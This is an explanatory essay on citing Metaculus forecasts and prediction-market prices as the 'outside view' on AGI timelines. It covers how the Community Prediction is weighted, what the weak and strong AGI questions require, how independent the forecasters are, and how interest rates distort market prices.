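# Citing Metaculus and prediction markets as the outside view on AGI timelines

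## How the Metaculus number is made and why people cite it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ, as do estimates of when it will arrive. People arguing about the date often cite the forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users, combines them and later scores them. Others cite the price on a prediction market. People who cite either one often claim that the crowd's date is the neutral starting point, or "outside view", and that anyone who expects AGI much sooner or much later should give a reason for departing from it.

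Two Metaculus questions serve this purpose. The weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. The strong AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened that August and sets a harder test. On 26 October 2026, the weak question had a median of 3 September 2027, meaning that half of the combined forecast's probability fell before that date. The quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the probability, were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The strong question had a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. By 6 December, its median had moved to 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters.

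Benjamin Todd used the strong question in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, his March 2025 review of expert opinion for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He covered Metaculus alongside AI company leaders, published AI researchers and two groups of superforecasters (people with exceptional records on short-range questions). He reported that, as of December 2024, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, cites the weak question instead. Its *Timelines to AGI* lists a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027 as the first forecast, before the ranges from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

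The 2027 and 2031 dates therefore belong to different questions. PauseAI gives only the median, while Todd also gives the 25% point. The spread is useful, since in October 2026 the middle half of the probability on the strong question covered about eight and a half years, and another quarter fell after October 2036.

### From sliders to a single date

A Metaculus user forecasts on one of these questions by drawing a curve over a range of dates. The area under the curve between any two dates is the chance that the event falls between them. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, one slider moves the peak of the curve and others change its shape. Someone who thinks AGI will come either very soon or much later can add a second curve and set its weight. The range can also have an open end, which lets users put probability past the last date. The weak question's range stops at 2200, and in August 2025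 the combined forecast had 2.3% after that.

Metaculus combines these curves into the Community Prediction, the figure people usually cite. It keeps only each user's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and gives the *i*-th oldest forecast a weight proportional to e^√i. On a yes-or-no question, the result is the weighted median of the users' probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus combines the weighted forecasts into one community curve, and the headline date is the median of that curve.

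Metaculus says it wants the Community Prediction to respond to big changes in opinion but stay fairly insensitive to outliers. Its rule of thumb is that if *N* people have forecast, about √N of them must enter or update a forecast to change the prediction substantially. For 1,900 people, that is about 44.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly the formula favours recent forecasts. The weights of the oldest *n* forecasts add up to approximately

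2(√n − 1) e^√n.

Suppose that all 1,900 forecasts on the strong question still stand. The square root of 1,900 is about 43.59. Without the newest 87 there are 1,813 left, and the square root of 1,813 is about 42.58. The older 1,813 therefore hold a share of (41.58 ÷ 42.59) × e^(−1.01), or about 36%, and the newest 87 hold the other 64%. (Eighty-seven is twice the square root of 1,900. Over that many places in the queue, a forecast's weight falls by a factor of about e, or 2.7.) The same sum gives the other rows here:

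| Forecasts | Share of all forecasts | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Newest 44 | 2.3% | 41% |
| Newest 87 | 4.6% | 64% |
| Newest 300 | 16% | 97% |
| Oldest 950 | 50% | 0.0002% |

"1,900 forecasters" is therefore a poor guide to how many people shape the number on a given day. Only the few hundred with the newest forecasts do. A forecast's influence depends on how many others are newer, not on its age in days, so the newest 87 may go back a long way in a quiet season but might all come from the same week after a striking AI release. A user can also "reaffirm" an unchanged forecast, which makes it count as new. This design seems sensible if the people who return have followed the evidence, but less reassuring if excitement brought them back.

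Metaculus also limits stale forecasts by letting them lapse, by default after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user renews them. This has little effect on questions as long as these. The weak question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is eighteen years, and by default no forecast will lapse before 2038. Old forecasts stay in the pool, and only the weighting keeps them from skewing the result.

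In the October figures, the lower quartile of the weak question, 23 September 2026, was already in the past, so the combined forecast had a quarter of its probability on dates that had gone by without a resolution. Stale forecasts may explain part of this. Some users may also believe that a qualifying system already exists and that nobody has yet put it through the required tests. Metaculus asks when a system meets the conditions, and it can settle that later, once the evidence is conclusive.

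### The aggregate Metaculus retired

For years Metaculus produced a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction. According to Metaculus, this aggregate gave more weight to forecasters with better past performance and then "extremised" the result, pushing it away from 50% (a combined 70% might become 77%). Aggregators usually extremise because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, which makes a plain average too cautious. Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its record is now available only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

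Readers of older articles can easily miss the change. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander described the site's forecast as an average "weighted by how often each forecaster has been right before". He was describing the Metaculus Prediction. The Community Prediction does not weight forecasters by track record, so a newcomer and a champion who update in the same minute count almost equally.

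In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Metaculus users instead state their probabilities directly and stake no money on them.

### What "outside view" means

The phrase "outside view" began as a name for a particular way of forecasting. Suppose a family wants to know how long its kitchen renovation will take. It could list the steps, estimate each one and add them up, which is the inside view. Or it could ignore the details of its own plan and find out how long other kitchen renovations took, which is the outside view in the original sense. Forecasters also call this reference class forecasting, because the forecast starts from statistics on how a class of similar past cases turned out.

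There are no past arrivals of AGI to count, so forecasters who apply the method to AGI have to choose a wider class of events. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, described several attempts in a review that used forecasts from 2022. Its staff gave the highest rating to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, which treats AI research since the field began as a run of trials that have all failed so far. The model uses that run, and a starting assumption about how hard the goal is, to estimate the chance that the next trial will succeed. It gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

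The Metaculus median in the same review was 2039. Epoch AI classed it as a "judgment-based" forecast rather than an outside view, and guessed that most such forecasts took an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning and trends in research inputs. If that guess is right, a person who cites Metaculus as the outside view is citing pooled inside views. That may be a good thing to do, but evidence that reference classes work does not support it.

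In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo described how people who discuss AI forecasting use "outside view", drawing on his memory of hundreds of conversations. He had heard it applied to reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, feeling that an idea sounds too weird, and deferring to a large group such as a market or a survey of experts. The use of "inside view" had spread in the same way. People called deferring to the many an outside view and deferring to a trusted few an inside view, and they applied both terms to a well-known model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

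Research supports reference class forecasting, and Kokotajlo thought the label "outside view" gave the same credibility to methods that lacked that support. He guessed that only roughly 20% of uses involved a reference class. He thought each of the methods, including deference, was sometimes appropriate, but he wanted people to drop the phrase and name what they were doing, for example by saying "I'm deferring to the markets on this one".

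Readers who replied to the post defended the distinction. One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody concludes that those words should go. This reader saw setting a word aside as an exercise to help people recall what they meant by it, after which they can use it again. Another reader still used both terms and offered a principle to unify the lists: outside-view reasoning concerns patterns and the general shape of things, while inside-view reasoning concerns mechanisms and specific claims about how something works. That reader added that neither label made a line of thought better, or "Backed By Science". Kokotajlo stood by his own proposal, but he called the milder one very sensible, which was that people should say more exactly what they mean when they use the phrase.

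Who is right in this exchange matters little for citing Metaculus. Kokotajlo's critics wanted to keep "outside view" as a loose name for a family of methods, and the second critic expressly denied that the name confers authority. Someone who says "the outside view is 2030" and means the Community Prediction is deferring to a crowd, and whether that is wise depends on the crowd.

### The case for citing it

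There are good reasons to cite the Metaculus number. It is public, so two people who disagree can at least look at the same figure. It changes as users revise their forecasts, whereas a survey or report starts to go out of date as soon as it is published. It also comes from people who have given explicit probabilities and expect to be scored on them.

Metaculus uses proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best score on average by entering what they actually believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a user who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points for entering 80% but only 21 for entering 90%. The FAQ also explains that an aggregate usually beats most of the people in it because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often. This holds only to the extent that the forecasters' errors differ, and forecasters who read the same news may well make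 the same errors.

Scoring gives forecasters less incentive on the AGI questions than on most others, however. Neither question has resolved, so nobody has received a final score on them yet. If the event happens early, the rules also dilute the score, because Metaculus averages it over the question's whole scheduled life and counts every remaining day as zero. If the weak question resolved on its October median of 3 September 2027, the scored period would be 7.6 years out of 180, or about 4%. An honest forecast would still be the best one to enter, but few points would depend on it. Users mostly rely on habit and skill from shorter questions when they forecast the AGI ones.

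Alexander made the most direct argument for using such numbers despite their faults. He compared a survey of AI researchers, the Metaculus questions and Cotra's model, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would need. He was not impressed by any of the results, but he thought discarding them would be a mistake, since they contained some information. He also argued that people who hear "we don't know" tend to treat uncertainty in both directions as a reason to lean in one, so that "it may not be soon" becomes "it will be late", or the reverse. The forecasters, he added, had already considered hype and status quo bias. A reader who shifts the date to correct for either is replacing hundreds of considered guesses with a hasty one, and "your attempt to invent a different number on the spot" will probably be worse.

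This is a reason to avoid casual corrections, but it does not make the Metaculus median a default that everyone must accept, and Alexander did not say that it did. He exempted people with more expertise than the experts, better forecasting records than the superforecasters or a more detailed model than the modellers. He also drew on all three sources together and recommended a range of 10 to 40 years from 2023. The strong question's current median of April 2030 is earlier than that range, though his range was for AI that can do anything a human can, which is a higher bar than the question's.

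Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each judgement-based forecast of AI timelines was to be well calibrated, that is, to give probabilities that match how often things happen. It then scaled the answers to add up to one and averaged them. Metaculus received 0.23. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, received 0.40, Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's forecast 0.12, and a 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08. These are shares of trust among five sources, so 0.23 does not mean that the staff gave Metaculus a 23% chance of being right, and Epoch AI warned against reading the weights too literally. The weights also date from October 2022, when the Metaculus forecast had 314 contributors. The ranking is still informative because it shows that people who studied timelines for a living trusted the open crowd more than the researcher survey but much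 less than a selected team, and gave no single source a majority of the weight.

Todd treated the number similarly. He gave some weight to all five of his groups and concluded that expert opinion could neither rule in nor rule out AGI before 2030. He preferred to form his own view by reasoning from what drives AI progress.

Consulting the number while also building one's own model is the middle position between deferring to Metaculus and ignoring it. The order probably matters, because a reader who looks up the median before thinking about the subject may be pulled toward it. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens to keep the earliest forecasts from influencing later ones in the same way. Someone who works out a date first and then finds the crowd five years away can look for the cause. The crowd may know of evidence that the reader missed, or the reader may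 have a better argument. Often the two dates will refer to different events. Todd objected to the Metaculus figure mainly for this last reason, arguing that the strong question requires skill with robots, yet a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

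## What must happen for the AGI questions to resolve

To find out whether they and the crowd mean the same event, readers have to look at the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how a forecasting question closes. Both AGI questions describe a system through four tests. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves the original wording of the weak question, and Metaculus set a harder list for the strong one:

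| Weak question, as it opened in 2020 | Strong question |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass the kind of Turing test that wins a Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd schema test | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many academic subjects |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt |
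| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Put together a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, using robot hardware |

In a Turing test, judges question a hidden machine and a hidden person and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges pick hard questions to try to expose the machine.

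The strong question's MMLU requirement has become easier to meet since the question opened. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) listed two thresholds, an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from 15 March 2026, lists only the 90% average. The 2024 median and the current one are therefore dates for slightly different events.

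### How far AI has got with the tests

Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Current models should solve these easily, and SAT mathematics too, where a score of 600 out of 800 was the 75th percentile in 2016. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026.

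The limit on SAT exams in the training data is unrelated to a model's ability. A developer would have to establish that its model was trained on fewer than ten of them and disclose this, and developers rarely disclose their training data. A model trained on much of the web was probably trained on more than ten. A lab could train one with the exams removed, but it would be expensive to do this just to meet the question's terms.

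On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 88.7% by February 2025, 1.3 points short of the required average. Models have improved so much since then that ability is unlikely to be the obstacle here either. They are less certain to reach the 90% required on APPS. Ånestrand found a score of 22% for GPT-4 and guessed that o3, a stronger OpenAI model, would get above 50%. He also found that most of the best models had no published score on either benchmark. APPS counts a solution only if it passes every check, so if more than a tenth of the problems had faulty checks, even a perfect programmer would miss 90%.

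*Montezuma's Revenge* is a platform game in which the player goes a long time without scoring, so a program that learns from points gets little feedback. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o correctly identified from the screen that it should fetch a key, but it consistently failed to carry out the plan. Specialised software does better. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared exploration algorithms on the game, and one, Go-Explore, reached all 24 rooms in 62% of runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames, or about 194 hours at 60 frames a second, which is nearly twice the limit. Go-Explore also cannot do any of the other tests.

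General models have become much better at games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after months of play, and Planned Obsolescence reports that the company's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. But Pokémon, unlike *Montezuma's Revenge*, waits for the player's next move, so these results don't show whether a general model could pass the Atari test.

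Robotics is probably the furthest behind, though it is improving quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 could not complete any of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot that people with AI help finished in 181 minutes. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, completed all but one of them in under ten minutes. But directing a walking robot takes much less dexterity than assembling a model kit.

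Both questions also require one "unified" system, integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs. One trader in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave this clause and the Atari game as the reasons for betting against it.

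People disagree about how much the clause achieves. Its defenders say that any single system able to pass four such different tests would be general enough to do many other things. A sceptic pointed out that a developer could train one language model further on each test, so that the same network passes all four and is no better at anything else. That would seem to meet the letter of the clause, but it matters less if the system that passes is a model people already use for many kinds of work. The criteria also leave a newer case unclear. A 2026 model could probably write an explorer like Go-Explore, run it and report on its progress, which might count either as one system learning the game or as one system using another.

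### A Turing test that someone has to stage

The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 essay, the finals had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person, so every program faced 100 minutes of questions. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The 2018 winner, a chatbot called Mitsuku, took bronze and fell far short of silver. The 2019 contest had no judges, and the organisers have not held another.

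The weak question can still resolve, because its wording covers any test of the same type. But somebody would have to hold such a test, and Metaculus would have to accept it as equivalent. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened after the last contest. Its five forecasters had a combined median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025.

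A program that imitated a person perfectly could still fail under the Loebner rules. If four judges could not tell the program from a person and guessed, it would have an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling the two or more needed for the medal. It would miss the medal about three times in ten, which fits badly with a criterion that requires it to pass "reliably". The strong question is less strict, since one demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test is well designed.

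Some of the weaknesses that judges could exploit are deliberate. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could ask both participants how to make a chemical weapon and see which one replies with a lecture. A model can also reveal itself by answering questions that few people could, such as the exact population of Norway. The 2023 essay's guess was that further training could fix this second weakness fairly easily. Training could probably fix the refusals too, because a person would also refuse and the model would only need to change its tone.

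Developers have little commercial reason to build a product that hides its knowledge and passes as human. A system with the necessary ability could exist for years before anyone adapted it and put it in front of judges. In that case, the date on Metaculus would partly be a forecast of when somebody organises a contest.

### Passing without AGI, and AGI without passing

In an online exchange about the two questions, when their medians stood at 2027 and 2032, David Mathers raised the same worry as Todd about office jobs. He argued that the tests are all quite short, so a system might pass them without being able to handle long-running tasks.

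The 2026 evidence partly supports him. Planned Obsolescence scored a set of January forecasts in August and found AI well ahead of expectations in mathematics, but still "very clearly far" from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. The expected obstacles were reliability and judgement. Task length alone seems to matter less than it did, given the 50 hours of Pokémon. The review also notes that easily specified tasks tend to be disproportionately easy for AI. Resolution criteria have to rely on such tasks, so this bias is hard to avoid.

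Forecasters also seem to expect a gap between systems that pass these tests and AI that beats people at everything. Alexander reported in 2023 that forecasters on another Metaculus question put this gap at one to five years. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether it will seem absurd to call the system that resolves the strong question AGI. The price in April 2026 implied a 76% chance that it would, but only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer largely by personal judgment.

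The Metaculus date may therefore be too early for someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can take over most jobs, but the robot test could make it too late. A system that did all the world's desk work but could not assemble the model Ferrari would not meet the strong question's criteria, though Mathers thought it would still be transformative. The creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* used the Metaculus tests as a starting point but left out robotics and said something even stronger was needed.

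OpenAI also leaves it out, at least as a separate requirement, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On 3 September 2026 the company launched GPT-6 Astra and said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. In *Welcome to the AGI era*, Franzen (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with those words. Three months later, Metaculus's strong question was still open, with a median in 2030.

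A developer's statement can resolve the strong question only if it says, confidently and credibly, that a system meets the four tests. Brockman did not claim this, so the 2030 median does not contradict him. The question can also resolve through a direct demonstration or a majority vote by its author and two AI experts. In each case, the recorded date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. If the committee decided in 2028 that a model first described in 2026 qualified, the answer would be 2026.

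### What forecasters have in mind

All this assumes that the forecasters have read the criteria, and Mathers was not sure that they had. Another commenter had called the Metaculus dates highly unreasonable given what the criteria require. Mathers replied that the questions were bad because their detailed conditions did not match what people intuitively mean by AGI, and nobody could tell whether users were forecasting the conditions or their own idea of AGI.

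The other commenter accepted that the criteria fit AGI imperfectly but thought the rest of this defence made matters worse. The commenter argued that Metaculus owes its reputation to forecasters who are supposed to read the criteria closely, and that those who go by a general feeling about AI are not doing that job. To the commenter, the dates looked too early because of the Turing test, where refusals are a problem, and the limit on SAT exams.

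The commenter is right about what forecasters should do, but an early date does not prove that they ignored the text. They may expect a lenient ruling. The weak question's rules send disputes to its author and two experts, who might well accept a system that clearly has the ability but was trained on too many SAT papers. Users also distinguish between the two questions, since the median for the strong one is more than two years later. Mathers' doubt still matters to anyone citing the number. If users are forecasting their own idea of AGI, the median may be closer to what the reader wants to know, but nobody can say what event it refers to.

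Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, later called its definition out of date and pointed people to a new question that he considered clearer and more thorough. The new question requires only a Turing test, with no robot, exam or coding benchmark. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the human contestants must have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails, and the contestants must try to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human contestants.

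With five human participants, 20% is one person, so the machine passes if at least half the judges name someone else as the most likely impostor. This largely removes the luck involved in the Loebner rules. If four judges guessed at random among the six participants, a perfect imitation would fail less than 2% of the time. Barnett's version also deals with the robotics objection, and expert judges can probe for general ability more flexibly than a fixed benchmark can. But the outcome now depends on somebody staging the test and a developer entering a model that does not give itself away by refusing.

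### Why precise criteria are still worth having

A vaguer question would avoid many of these problems, but Metaculus could not score it fairly. Without written tests, Brockman could say that AGI had arrived, his critics could say it had not, and every forecaster could claim to have been right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes two unattractive options for question writers. They can leave the concept loose and accept that forecasters will be talking about slightly different things, or they can put a great deal of work into specifying it. Forecasting seems to work best with clear definitions, but Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who contributed to the essay, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" alone.

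Alexander suggested that the details may matter less than they appear to, because the two Metaculus questions had "more or less moved together". He took this as a sign that they were tracking AI progress in general and not a particular bundle of tasks. If so, a change in the median is informative even to a reader who has no interest in specific tasks such as Atari games. But the medians would also move together if users were ignoring the criteria, as Mathers feared. Checking how the medians change after specific news could help distinguish the two explanations. If users are following the criteria, a breakthrough in robot assembly should bring the strong date forward and barely affect the weak one. Questions that move together can still both be years off, so Alexander's argument supports relying on them more for the direction of change than for the date itself.

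Another remedy is to combine several overlapping questions into an index instead of relying on a single definition. *Hurdles of using forecasting* recommends this approach, which comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An AGI index might include the strong question, a version without the robot and Barnett's Turing test. A flaw in any one question would then matter less, and the spread between their dates would show how much of the disagreement about timelines is about definitions. The essay warns that an index takes more resources, that forecasters can find near-identical questions dull, and that some concepts stay ambiguous however many questions people write. An index would also help little if forecasters answered every question from the same general impression of how fast AI is moving.

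## Who makes the forecasts and how independent they are

Even when skilled forecasters answer nearly the same question, their dates can be decades apart. One example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of them estimated when a single system would first pass four tests. The Turing test, the exam questions and the coding benchmark came from the strong AGI question. The fourth test, *Montezuma's Revenge*, replaced the robot and the model Ferrari.

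Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered this question. Some of the experts worked on other risks, such as nuclear war, but the nine who specialised in AI also had a median of 2046. On 31 October 2022, the day forecasting closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one.

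Samotsvety (2023), the small team that Epoch AI's staff trusted most, defined AGI as an AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who is more knowledgeable than 95% of people and can consult experts. Eight members gave forecasts in January 2023. On average, they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, and their median dates averaged 2041.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent dates from an April and May survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

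People who quote the 2050 figure should add that it is conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Experts put the 75% point of the conditional forecast at 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

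The date also depends on how long it takes to convince a majority of the panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised an earlier LEAP question for a related reason. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking panellists for a probability directly.

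| Forecasters | Time of forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | October 2022 | The weak question's four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, strong question | October 2022 | The strong question's four tests | 2040 |
| XPT experts | October 2022 | Three of the strong tests and *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | As for the XPT experts | 2060 |
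| Samotsvety | January 2023 | One demanding Turing test | 2041 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Outperforming professionals at desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | As for the LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Separating the people from the definitions

Hadshar judged the XPT tests to be harder than the weak question's test and easier than the strong question's. If the same people had answered all three questions, the XPT date should have fallen between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 years after the end of that range. The gap must come from who answered and how they worked, because a test easier than the strong question's should have produced an earlier date. XPT participants debated in teams and competed for prizes for good written arguments, while Metaculus users can forecast alone and write nothing.

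Forecasts also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Those who had also answered the XPT question had given AI a 50% chance of passing the four tests by 2060. Some of the difference may be noise, since the survey didn't reward accuracy and the answers were not very consistent. For example, about 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

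Timing explains part of the gap between Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the tournament had closed and before Samotsvety met. Samotsvety had previously given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. By January it had raised that to roughly 50%, and it attributed the increase partly to time spent with the newest systems.

Both groups had strong short-range records, however, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* treats the contrast between them as a warning. An organiser who wants "good forecasters" can recruit a bullish group or a bearish one without meaning to. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important may have been keener to take part. An earlier exercise, Samotsvety (2022), allows a rough check because it reported separate figures for the five of its eleven forecasters who had not been highly engaged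 in effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, before they joined. Those five put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 14%, against 25% for the whole group, but gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher chance, 86% against 81%. In this tiny sample, the selection affected views about danger more than timing.

The LEAP results are harder to compare with Metaculus. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the strong question had a median of September 2032, about 17 years before the LEAP experts' date. The LEAP definition covers every desk occupation, which probably explains much of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking both groups the same question. Superforecasters also don't reliably give later dates than experts, since their date was 14 years later in the XPT but three years earlier in LEAP.

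Less is known about who the Metaculus forecasters are. Anyone can open an account, and the strong question's page lists the number of forecasters but not their occupations or backgrounds. *Hurdles of using forecasting* describes forecasting as mostly an unpaid hobby. Metaculus' scoring encouraged people to forecast on many questions, so they tended to spend little time on each, and many hobbyists left as their careers advanced. People who find AGI far-fetched have little reason to keep their forecasts on it up to date. That probably makes the crowd's dates earlier, although the people who stay may be better informed.

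### How many opinions 1,900 forecasters amount to

A short formula shows how much shared errors weaken a crowd's average. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. If the errors were unrelated, a group of *m* people would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

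m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,900 forecasters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the effective number of independent forecasters is 1,900 ÷ 380.8, or about 5. A hundred forecasters with the same correlation already gives 4.8, so the other 1,800 add almost nothing. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however large the crowd.

The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. At 0.05, the equivalent number of independent forecasters would be about 20, and at 0.01 it would be about 95. Nobody can measure the correlation from one unresolved question, because that requires forecasters' errors on many resolved ones. The formula also assumes a simple average, but the Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The exact count would therefore differ, though a median also can't remove an error that most forecasters share.

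Metaculus's scoring rewards accurate dissent, which discourages people from copying a number they disbelieve. But an honest forecast need not be independent. Someone who looks at the median, finds it reasonable and enters something similar has followed the rules while adding very little information. *Hurdles of using forecasting* notes that scoring rules also often discourage forecasters from sharing what they know.

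Wide quartiles on Metaculus don't by themselves show that users disagree, because the combined curve mixes disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty. In October 2025, the quartiles on the strong question were October 2028 and June 2045, but they would have been just as wide if every user had drawn that same broad curve. Individual forecasts are better evidence of disagreement. The eight Samotsvety medians ran from 2034 to 2060, even though the members had met to discuss the question. People who disagree that much can still share an error, for example if all eight medians were ten years too late.

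Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. During the XPT, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI specialists' median dates grew by 35%.

### One report behind several forecasts

Metaculus users can attach "key factors" to a question. On 6 December 2026, the list on Metaculus' strong question included *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The post predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its biggest source was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice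 as fast as its historical rate.

Many other people changed their forecasts after the same METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected new predictions from the AI Futures Project, the researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others. The strong question's median moved almost seven months earlier between 26 October and 6 December. METR's report may have contributed, though its listing as a key factor doesn't show how many forecasters read the post or changed their minds because of it.

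The AI Futures post, a Metaculus median that has moved earlier, and a similar date from a colleague who follows both may all rest on METR's report. Someone who treats them as three independent forecasts would then be counting the report three times. Say this person had given AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, and the report was twice as likely to appear if AGI was coming by then as if it was not. Counting the report once would raise the chance to 40%, while counting it three times would raise it to 73%.

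Lists of forecasts can make related forecasts look independent. The chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* lists Metaculus as its own entry alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Benjamin Todd. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote the AI Futures post together, Lifland also contributed to Samotsvety's 2023 update, and Todd's own review covered Metaculus. The chart is a reasonable way to show how individual views have changed, but anyone who averaged its 15 entries would count some evidence several times. The XPT was not fully independent of Metaculus either, since its participants discussed Metaculus's AI forecasts and argued that they had an optimistic bias.

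People who share a source can still draw different conclusions from it. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later decided that people were updating too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that the report concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything. That step might depend on collecting data from other fields. A colleague who had considered this argument and still moved to an earlier date would add some evidence, so it helps to ask people why their date changed as well as what it is now.

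### What a market price adds

Traders on a prediction market lose money if they are careless and can profit by correcting a wrong price, which should attract well-informed people. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. But unlike bets on model releases, which usually pay out soon, bets on AGI may tie up money for years.

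Suppose a contract pays a dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader thinks this is 60% likely. The expected payout is 60 cents. At 5% annual interest, 60 cents in ten years is worth 0.60 ÷ 1.05¹⁰ today, or about 37 cents, so the trader won't pay more than that. Reading a price of 37 cents as a 37% chance would understate the trader's estimate by 23 percentage points.

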